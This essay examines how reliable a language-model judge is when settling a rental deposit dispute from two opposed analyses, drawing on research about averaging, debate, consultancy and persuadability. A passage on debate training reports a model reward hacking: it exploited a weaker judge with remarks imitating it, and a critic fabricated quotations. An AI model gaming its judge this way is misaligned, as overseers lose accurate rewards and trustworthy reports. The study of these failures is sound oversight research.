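When checking an answer is easier than producing one, a model could be a better judge than its own answers suggest. Chen and colleagues accept this and limit their model to questions with a single answer, where the judge has no marking scheme or outside evidence. Their examples of easy checks include testing the units or one step of a proof.

Some parts of the deposit dispute are like this. If the landlord's analysis lists $1,500 for painting and $450 for the door, the judge can see without knowing any law that the total exceeds the $1,800 deposit. If the statute is in the prompt, the judge can check the deadline with a simple comparison. Either analysis can also remind the judge of a rule it wouldn't have recalled, such as that paint loses value with age. This may be partly why the small models that Li and Li tested did better when judging candidate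 answers than when answering directly.

The advantage disappears when checking a claim takes the same knowledge as answering the question. If a judge lacks the knowledge to tell whether three years of scuffs count as ordinary wear, it can't get that knowledge by rereading two analyses that are both based on the assumption that they don't. Models also tend to approve answers, which makes this worse. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made about 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers.

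The judge can check more of the dispute if it is given the lease and the statute, then asked to list the premises both analyses rely on and cite a passage for or against each one. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar instruction by numbering the sentences in the source and requiring a citation for every reported error. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of errors found dropped by only half a percentage point.

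## Merging the two answers, averaging them or picking one

A judge that has to cite a passage for every premise can't rely on the two conclusions alone, but most people ask only for a decision. If one analysis gives the landlord $1,800 and the other gives him nothing, the judge could name a figure in between, adopt one of the analyses, or write a blend that sounds like both. It can do any of these without determining whether three years of scuffs count as ordinary wear.

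### What the midpoint contains

Suppose the question is whether the landlord can charge for repainting, and the model's neutral answer gives this a 70% probability. In log-odds, that is L = ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. The landlord's framing raises the log-odds by a, and the tenant's lowers them by b. The midpoint of the two framed answers is

½[(L + a) + (L − b)] = L + (a − b)/2

Both answers contain L, so averaging leaves it intact. The framings cancel only if they are equally strong.

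| Framings | a | b | Landlord's answer | Tenant's answer | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's is stronger | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Equally strong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

In the first row, the midpoint is nine points above the neutral answer because the landlord's framing had the stronger effect. In the second, the midpoint is exactly the neutral answer, 0.70. Averaging the percentages instead of the log-odds would give 0.66. But if the law doesn't let the landlord charge for repainting, 0.70 was a mistake, and averaging brings it back. Averaging can therefore undo the effect of framing, but it adds no knowledge. A judge that always ended up at the neutral answer would have a net gain of zero.

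The midpoint could still correct a wrong answer. In this example, it would fall below 50% if the tenant's framing moved the model by about 1.7 more than the landlord's did. But the correction would result from how the tenant wrote her message, and the same imbalance could introduce an error on another question.

Averaging would do better if models moved more easily toward the truth than away from it. Seo and colleagues' results seem to suggest that they do, since right opinions corrected wrong answers more often than wrong opinions overturned right ones. However, the models may just have been less sure of their wrong answers, so the same pressure was enough to change them.

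### Why averaging works better for forecasts

Averaging has a better record when the answers come from different models. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined probability forecasts of real events from 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, a weighted average of the probabilities from at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the best single forecaster. The researchers also tested log-odds pooling, which takes a weighted sum of the forecasts' log-odds. With both weights set to one half, this gives the midpoint in the formula above.

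Averaging two forecasters' log-odds typically reduces the error by about 30% if their errors are independent and of the same typical size. But when one model writes both analyses, any error in L is in both of them, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Peng and colleagues also learned their weights from earlier questions with known outcomes, which the landlord and the tenant don't have.

If the two users had used different chatbots, averaging the answers might help a little, although models make many of the same mistakes. Some methods do more than average. A forecasting supervisor that searches for new evidence can improve on L, and two models that work through their disagreement together might too.

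### Picking a side when the evidence is mixed

Judges often pick a side even when their instructions allow another answer. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 fact-checking claims that annotators had labeled as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. They received the evidence the annotators had collected for both sides, so a failed search can't explain a one-sided verdict. The instructions explained in detail when to answer "conflicting", and all three worked examples ended in that verdict.

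The judges still chose one side on 21% to 48% of the claims. When the instructions only named and briefly described the four verdicts, the range was 59% to 64%. The judges also chose a side on 9% to 29% of the claims that the dataset labeled as having too little evidence, so the problem isn't limited to conflicts.

Xu then kept the same detailed instructions but had each judge list the evidence for and against the claim before giving a verdict. The last column of the table shows how often the judges answered "conflicting" when the evidence pointed only one way, before and after this change.

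| Judge | One-sided verdicts, brief instructions | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and listing | False "conflicting" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 18% | 9% → 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 5% → 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 48% | 39% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 25% | 18% → 13% |

Listing both sides first helped three of the four judges, and Mistral's changes could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but 11 more false "conflicting" verdicts. Much of its improvement therefore came from answering "conflicting" more often in general. gpt-oss-120b improved without giving more false "conflicting" verdicts.

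A judge can recognize a conflict and still give a one-sided verdict. In a fresh chat, Xu asked only whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. The other two models didn't answer this question reliably enough to count. The landlord and the tenant could ask in a separate chat for the best evidence on each side, then check whether the verdict addressed it.

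Taking the majority verdict of several models can hide a conflict that one of them detected. In a panel of three older models, 13 of 27 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims were two-to-one votes in which the third model picked neither side.

But some of these one-sided verdicts may be reasonable. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes it for healthy people but includes a caveat about lung patients who wear N95 masks for a long time. The panel called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96, and many readers would agree. When two people reviewed 20 of the dataset's claims, one marked three as conflicts that a verdict should preserve, and the other marked two different ones. The share of verdicts that were wrong is therefore uncertain. The effect of the instructions is clearer, because it was measured by comparing verdicts on the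 same claims.

### Compromises that favor one side

A verdict that sounds balanced may still favor one party. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed roles of equal authority, such as a buyer who wants to pay as little as possible and a seller who wants the highest price. The models mentioned a conflict in 96% of responses when asked whether the two roles were compatible, but in only half when performing ordinary tasks in both roles.

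In the tasks, 45% of responses followed one role, 30% blended the two, 23% answered from each role separately and 2% refused. A model grader rated 35% of the blends as leaning toward one role. Among blends of the buyer and seller roles, 62% leaned toward the buyer and 7% toward the seller. A second grader put the overall share of leaning blends at 54%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

The form of the answer also depended on how the prompt presented the roles. The models more often answered as each persona in turn when the prompt described two separate personas, and more often followed just one when it combined their traits without naming them. Lee and colleagues found that such changes affected the form of the answers almost nine times as much as ordinary rewording did.

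These models were following conflicting instructions rather than weighing evidence, and their tasks had no correct compromise, so the study can't show how accurately a judge would divide the deposit. It does suggest looking at the amount a judge awards rather than how balanced the explanation sounds. A judge could give both parties equal space and still let the landlord keep $1,500.

### Blending claims that contradict each other

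False synthesis means combining two contradictory positions into a compromise instead of reporting that they conflict. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Polistemics*, using party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash to state a party's position on a policy based on two passages. One gave the party's real position. The other came from the ideologically closest party with the opposite position, but the researchers had changed the name so that both passages seemed to describe the same party.

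If one passage says a party supports military aid to Ukraine and the other says the party opposes it, the model should report the contradiction. Answering that the party supports limited aid would be false synthesis, because neither passage says so.

The models averaged 80% for the German election when the passages contradicted each other, compared with 97% when they had one clear passage. The scores cover accuracy, impartiality and appropriate confidence, and false synthesis was only one of the failures. In the German cases, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first passage, while Claude referred to both without fully covering either. The preference for the first passage didn't appear in the Dutch cases. In the German cases, the first passage tended to contain the party's real position, so the models may have chosen it because it matched what they already knew.

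Models typically merged the answers about two newer parties, Germany's BSW and the Netherlands' BBB. Peters and colleagues suggest that models with little prior knowledge of a party may not recognize that the evidence is inconclusive, although the topics may also have been harder. Other models graded all the answers, and no human checked the grades.

A private lease is an extreme case of weak prior knowledge, because the model has probably never seen it. If the landlord's analysis says the lease requires the tenant to repaint and the tenant's says it doesn't, a judge might conclude she has to do some of the repainting. This moderate-sounding conclusion is a claim about the lease that neither analysis makes.

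### When a middle verdict is justified

The right answer can also be between the two. If the landlord can deduct $300 for the door and nothing for the paint, each analysis is right about one item, and deciding the items separately gives the $300.

A legal rule can also produce a partial deduction. Suppose the scuffs go beyond ordinary wear, repainting costs $1,500, and the law spreads the cost of paint over five years. After a three-year tenancy, two fifths of the paint's value is left, so the landlord can deduct $600 for the paint and $300 for the door. The total, $900, is also the midpoint between $1,800 and nothing, so a reader can't tell from the figure alone whether the judge applied the law or averaged the two amounts.

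Uncertainty about the law is another reason for a middle verdict, but that verdict should be worded differently. If courts could decide the repainting question either way, the judge model should report that and perhaps assign each outcome a 50% chance. Ruling that the landlord is entitled to half would be a different claim, even if half would be a sensible settlement.

Asking the model for an amount and a reason for each item makes an unjustified verdict easier to spot, but the model can still pick $900 first and then write a breakdown that adds up to it. A stronger test is to change the facts and see whether the verdict changes as it should.

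### Testing a middle verdict

Each row of the table changes one thing in the last example. A new fact goes into the judge's list of facts and replaces any conflicting statement in the analyses. The analyses' conclusions stay at $1,800 and $0, except in the row with the tenant's added demand, where one of them changes.

| Change | Verdict based on the items | Verdict based on the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
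| None | $900 | $900 |
| The tenancy lasted four years instead of three | $600 | $900 |
| A move-in photo shows that the door was already broken | $600 | $900 |
| The tenant's analysis also demands $600 in compensation, with no legal basis | $900 | $600 |
| The landlord's analysis makes the same argument twice | $900 | $900 |

The longer tenancy and the photo are evidence for the tenant, so they should lower the landlord's share. Her extra demand isn't evidence, so it should change nothing. A judge that splits the difference gets all three wrong and would also reward whoever makes the more extreme demand. A judge that adopts one analysis would repeat that analysis's conclusion in every row, so the longer tenancy and the photo wouldn't change its verdict either. Repeating the landlord's argument can expose a judge that is swayed by repetition, but not one that splits the difference.

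This kind of test is older than most work on model judges. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023), DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues had models up to GPT-4 summarize film reviews and medical trials. They removed a growing share of a film's positive or negative reviews and measured whether the tone of the summary changed to match. Summaries written by people closely followed the balance of the reviews, while the models' summaries generally changed too little. Yet shuffling the reviews, which should not have affected the tone, often changed it.

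In a harder version of the test, DeYoung and colleagues removed medical trials until the overall statistical result should have flipped. GPT-4's summaries then matched the correct result 53% of the time, compared with 64% in the original test. These percentages are rough because the program that classified the summaries agreed with the correct result on only 69% of human-written ones. The models are old, but the same test would work on a current judge.

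A model can also change its verdict too much. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models a series of experimental results and asked after each one how likely a biological hypothesis was. On average, every model raised its estimate after supporting results and lowered it after opposing ones. The researchers then compared the size of these changes with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, using a slope β that is 1 if the changes are the right size and below 1 if they are too large.

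Every model had a β below 1, meaning its changes were too large. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, whose changes were about eight times too large. The best was 0.89, for a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were between the two. A judge that sees the photo of the door should lower the landlord's share, but lowering it from $900 to nothing would be an overreaction, because the photo has no bearing on the paint.

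*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that redundant evidence still influenced models that had seen both sides, though less than when the models started with only their own beliefs. The models were also less likely to change their beliefs if the supporting evidence came first, so a tester should repeat each change with the two analyses in the opposite order.

The judge's confidence can't replace these tests. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave models biomedical questions with documents that supported opposite answers. Four models became more certain when a correct document was added ahead of an incorrect one, even though the evidence now conflicted.

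When the judge picks one answer, another test is whether it keeps that choice after seeing the rival answer more often. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, had four small models choose between conflicting answers to competition mathematics problems. They then asked again, showing the chosen answer once and its strongest rival twice, with different reasoning each time. The models abandoned 59.8% of their wrong choices but only 19.1% of their right ones, a gap of 40.7 percentage points. Repeating the original question unchanged also led the models to abandon wrong choices more often than right ones, but the gap was 32.5 points.

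If such a judge is right 60% of the time at first, these rates imply that its choice is right about 75% of the time when it survives the test and about 32% of the time when it doesn't. In the deposit case, if the judge sides with the tenant, the landlord could have the chatbot write a second version of his analysis with the same conclusion, then give the judge all three texts. If the verdict changes, neither party should rely on it. An unchanged verdict could still be wrong, since the mathematics judges kept about 40% of their wrong choices.

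## What debate experiments show about judges of opposed arguments

A second version of the landlord's analysis gives the judge more to read but no reply to the tenant's. In a debate, each side replies to the other and tries to expose its mistakes. Researchers study debate mainly as a way for people, or weaker models, to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Their experiments also help show when a judge learns from opposed arguments and when it would do as well without them.

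### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to refute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which system gave more true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by finding flaws in what the other wrote.

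"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and doesn't have to research every destination.

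The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a landlord's agent overstates the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to read only one. The opponent asks the agent for totals for the first 512 and the last 512. If these add up to the false total, at least one must be false, and the opponent points to it. After ten rounds of halving, the dispute is about a single receipt, which the judge can read. Lying is harder here because the agent has to invent a new false figure in every round, while the opponent only has to point to it. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

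In theory, a judge who can only make quick checks could use a debate between perfect debaters to settle any problem in the class PSPACE. The same judge checking a single answer could settle only problems in NP, a class most researchers believe is much smaller. But the judge must be able to check the final step of the debate, and the opponent must be able to find the lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim about lying as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

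### How a framed pair differs from a debate

The landlord's and the tenant's analyses lack most of the features that help a judge in a debate. The chatbot wrote each one without seeing the other, so it could not look for the other's flaws or rebut its claims. If the landlord's analysis gives the wrong deadline, the tenant's corrects it only if it happens to discuss deadlines. Both analyses can also be wrong, whereas researchers usually give one debater the correct answer to defend.

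Debate experiments include comparison conditions, some of which are closer to a framed pair than debate is. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In double consultancy, the judge reads two independently written arguments, one for each answer.

| | Debate | Double consultancy | Framed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each author answer the other? | Yes | No | No |
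| What is each author's task? | To beat the other | To persuade the judge of an assigned answer | To help a user, whose view may sway the answer |
| Can both answers be wrong? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |

Double consultancy is the better guide to what happens in the third chat, but it is imperfect because a model that has to defend a wrong answer may argue differently from one that has drifted toward it to agree with a user.

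### When the judge cannot see the evidence

In the first experiments with people, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help participants answer reading-comprehension questions, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recount in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

Later experiments had better results when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A program checked their quotations against the story, so the judge could tell which ones were genuine.

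| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, which supports the claim about lying. But the judges had a lot to gain from the debates because they knew almost nothing about the story without help. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, far more often than one that relied on the debate.

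Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, including some where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is an easy baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge's own direct answer, which is the neutral answer in this setting, is a harder baseline.

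On the text-only questions with no hidden evidence, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than when answering directly, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which had also written the debates, both did worse with debate. The Gemini Pro 1.5 result is the closest match to the deposit dispute if one chatbot writes both analyses and then judges them.

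In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A critic that is a copy of the judge has no such advantage unless it has information the judge lacks.

These models are old. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering direct questions than for judging debates. Judges trained for the task might do better.

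One result does support giving the judge two texts instead of one. In some comparisons, the first author argued for the answer it would have given anyway. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often if an opponent argued against it than if the author argued alone, as a consultant. Judges who heard an opponent also rejected more correct answers, so an opponent makes judges more skeptical as well as better informed.

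### How much the replies matter

The missing replies may be a smaller problem for framed pairs than the theory suggests. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the effect of showing a judge both sides from the effect of letting the sides reply to each other. Their judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on earlier debates, again answered questions about stories it couldn't read.

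The judge was right 68% of the time after reading one side. Combining its separate scores for the two sides raised this to 72%, and letting it read both sides together raised it to 75%. In a full debate, where the sides could also reply, it was right 77% of the time. Most of the improvement came from reading both sides. Verdicts were as accurate after debates with only opening statements as after two-turn debates.

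The small models that wrote these arguments may have been poor at rebuttal, but Kenton and colleagues used a much stronger model and also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Asking the chatbot to write a rebuttal for each side of the deposit dispute might expose a particular error, but these results give little reason to expect a large improvement.

Replies can even make the judge less accurate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, acted as judges. Their average accuracy was 57.0% when they read the models' independent arguments and 49.2% when they read a debate. Guessing randomly between the two answers would have given 50%.

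### Cooperation instead of competition

Jiang and colleagues proposed replacing the contest with a joint search for the answer. The two models read each other's arguments and identify the crux, the premise or step behind their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and they repeat this until they agree or reach five turns. In the deposit case, the crux might be whether three years of scuffs count as ordinary wear.

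Judges who read these exchanges averaged 62.1%. In a comparison of judges of different strength that used one pair of debaters, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but debate did better by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups.

The judge contributed little to the success of cooperation. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted their conclusion in 605 of 607. When they agreed on a wrong answer, the judge almost never corrected them. Cooperation shifts the decision from the judge to the two models, which helps only if they reason well together.

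On these questions, always taking the initial answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have been right slightly more often on average than judges who read the cooperative exchanges (64.6% against 62.1%). This rule would have done better than cooperation for one pair of models (64.4% against 56.5%) and worse for the other (64.9% against 67.6%). A user may not know which model is more accurate on a given subject, but the comparison shows that the full procedure added little.

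For the landlord and the tenant, the more useful part of the method may be identifying the crux of their disagreement. If two copies of the same chatbot try to resolve the disagreement, they could easily return to the answer the model would have given to a neutral question, though they might still combine facts that only one user had supplied.

### What the judge believed beforehand

A judge's accuracy after a debate shows little unless researchers also know what the judge would have answered beforehand. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each judge chose a statement and gave a confidence score before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose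 again.

The researchers also controlled what judges believed about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, is more likely to believe a false statement about how the US government regulated them. About half the human judges started with the correct general belief and half with the wrong one, so the researchers could measure whether debate corrected more judges than it misled.

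People judged more accurately after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while accuracy in a separate group that read a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Another group read the debate and then answered a question about a related statement instead of the debated one. Its accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change could be due to chance.

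The model judges started with much more knowledge. The table shows results for five of them when the researchers hadn't told them what to believe. Each p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if debate had no effect.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
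| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |

If we treat the answer before the debate as the neutral answer, GPT-5.2 had a net gain of about 11 correct verdicts per 200 debates, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a net loss of about 13. GPT-5.2's gain only just reached statistical significance and Claude's loss fell just short of it, so neither result is strong evidence of how that model would judge other disputes. The three small open-weight models all became less accurate. Gemma 3 4B had the clearest drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

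Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their model judges had probably seen most of the relevant facts in training. That would explain why they gained less from debate than the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, who couldn't have known what happened in the stories.

In other tests, the researchers told the models to start with a true or a false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief it started with. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often. Its accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it was still wrong about four times in five. The models may have been playing the role they were given, so these figures may overstate how often they would keep their own mistaken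 beliefs after a debate. Still, a judge that wrongly believes tenants must pay for every scuff could become more certain of it after reading both analyses.

### Panels of judges

Adding judges helped people more than it helped models. When Carro and colleagues combined the human verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Each person had answered alone, and the verdicts were grouped only in the analysis. Discussion among people after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterward. People who discussed the question with two models improved slightly, from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this could be due to chance.

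In the model panels, the researchers assigned the correct belief to some judges and the wrong belief to the others, so accuracy started near 50% in many of the tests. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% after the debate, which is not a clear improvement, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. When the three copies had to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion, mostly because panels that started with a correct majority abandoned it.

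The models tended to follow the majority, and in panels of identical models, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In panels of three with no requirement to agree, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models alone.

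Someone who wants several opinions on the deposit should therefore ask different models in separate chats and compare their answers, without asking them to reach a consensus. The models may still make the same important mistake.

### When one side has a better advocate

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested model judges on legal disputes, so their study is the closest in subject to the deposit case. They used summaries of 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models each wrote arguments for both parties without seeing the other side's arguments, much as in a framed pair. Twenty judge configurations, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument for each party.

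These cases have no agreed correct answer, so the study measures how much the verdict depends on who wrote the arguments. Each advocate argued both sides of the cases at random. If only the merits mattered, any two advocates would win equally often against each other. The researchers measure the departure from that result by

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the number of wins for each advocate, and n is the number of trials between them. The stronger advocate's share of wins is 0.5 + p, so p is 0 when the advocate's identity made no difference and 0.5 when one advocate always won.

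The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. When the judges were large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it won roughly 66% to 79% of the time. If the landlord used a better chatbot than the tenant, he could therefore win more often with the same facts and law.

Some of this influence may be legitimate, because a better advocate can find a legal point that the judge would have missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and had it compete against the same model without the summary. The version with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, but usually by a small margin. Two law graduates who judged which of two arguments for the same party was better agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

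A low persuadability score doesn't show that a judge is independent. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, its verdict changed in 58% of trials, about what a coin toss would produce. When it read an argument only for the side it had initially rejected, it changed its verdict 82% of the time. It probably appeared independent because it couldn't tell which of two opposed arguments was stronger. The larger closed models were much steadier. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

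Here too, the judge changed its verdict more often when challenged in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, changed its verdict in 11% of cases when a new prompt contained only the opposing argument, and in 55% when a user gave the same argument in reply to its earlier decision. This gap is much larger than the average Kim and Khashabi found, which is another reason not to argue with a verdict in the same chat.

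### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed training models through many debates, not holding a single debate to settle a question. Arnesen and colleagues found early evidence that such training helps the judge. As their debaters learned to win, judge accuracy rose by four percentage points, and the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. Training consultants to persuade the judge had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

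Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the idea with stronger models on mathematics problems. In the ordinary version, a model wrote solutions and a weaker judge rewarded those it rated correct. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

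In the debate version, the researchers also trained the model to criticize its own solutions, rewarding it as critic when the judge rejected them. The judge stayed reliable much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because someone training without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

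But the critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. With a weakened judge and a word limit, it made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think some form of judge hacking is the default unless the rules restrict the players.

In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions side by side, with no critic. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster than it did a judge that saw a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Comparing two framed answers uses the same format, so it may have the same problem. But the problem developed through repeated training on the judge's verdicts, so the result doesn't show that a single comparison in a third chat would go wrong in the same way.

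### Whether debate supports using a model judge

Supporters of a model judge can point out that opposed arguments have helped judges reach the truth, sometimes by a wide margin, and that most of the benefit in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues remained without any replies. The landlord and the tenant also each know facts that the judge doesn't, and these facts are something like the hidden story. If his analysis mentions the broken door and hers mentions how long she lived there, the judge learns more from both texts than from either one alone.

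The judge can't check those facts, which weakens this argument. Khan and colleagues gave their judges verified quotations, whereas the deposit analyses contain only what the users said and how the chatbot interpreted it. Adding the lease and the inventory would fix this, but then the judge could read the documents itself. Kenton and colleagues found that even their weakest judge did best when it answered directly from the source. Opposed analyses might still help when a file is too long for the judge to read carefully, by pointing to the relevant clauses.

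Without hidden evidence, the case for a model judge depends on whether arguments alone can correct its existing beliefs. They sometimes did for GPT-5.2, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest that arguments can also do harm. A user can't easily tell which to expect, and the risk of harm is probably greater when the judge wrote both texts.

On balance, the experiments support showing a judge both sides rather than only one. They give no good reason to expect the judge to do better with two framed answers than with a neutral question and the same documents. None of the experiments tested that comparison with texts slanted toward what a user wanted, and most of them guaranteed that one of the two answers was right.

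The human results suggest that the landlord and the tenant could exchange their analyses and read them before asking any model to decide. People who knew little about a topic improved after reading both sides, and those who were at least 75% confident afterward were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. The landlord and the tenant may be harder to convince than the people in the experiment because they have money at stake. But unlike a judge in a third chat, each of them knows which statements about the flat are false.

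## When judges check claims instead of summarizing them

A judge that has never seen the flat can still test many statements about it, for example by looking for a clause in the lease or adding up the landlord's costs. This kind of verification can lead to a figure that neither analysis contains. Two studies come close to measuring what verification adds. One recorded whether judges tested what a critic told them. The other compared a judge that could look things up with judges that could only read.

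### A proposer, a critic and a judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues gave language models three roles. The proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. The critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the solution and states whether it agrees. The judge, a weaker model, reads the exchange and labels the solution correct or incorrect. The consultancy condition has no critic, so the judge reads only the solution and the proposer's defense.

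The critic is free to agree, unlike the assigned opponents in most earlier debate experiments. It also has no hidden evidence to reveal, because the judge sees the same problem.

The models worked on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Hidden tests determined whether each program worked. To solve a puzzle, a model had to infer a rule from examples of colored grids and produce the exact output grid.

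Most solutions were correct, so a judge could have reached a respectable accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which averages a score for the label "correct" and a score for the label "incorrect". The score for each label is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of solutions that rightly got the label, FP the number that wrongly got it, and FN the number that should have got it but didn't. Suppose a judge approves all 100 solutions it checks, and 70 are correct. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

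The table shows how much higher macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy, and how often a correct verdict included the judge's own check. The ranges cover versions with and without later speeches.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Own check, no critic | Own check, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
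| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

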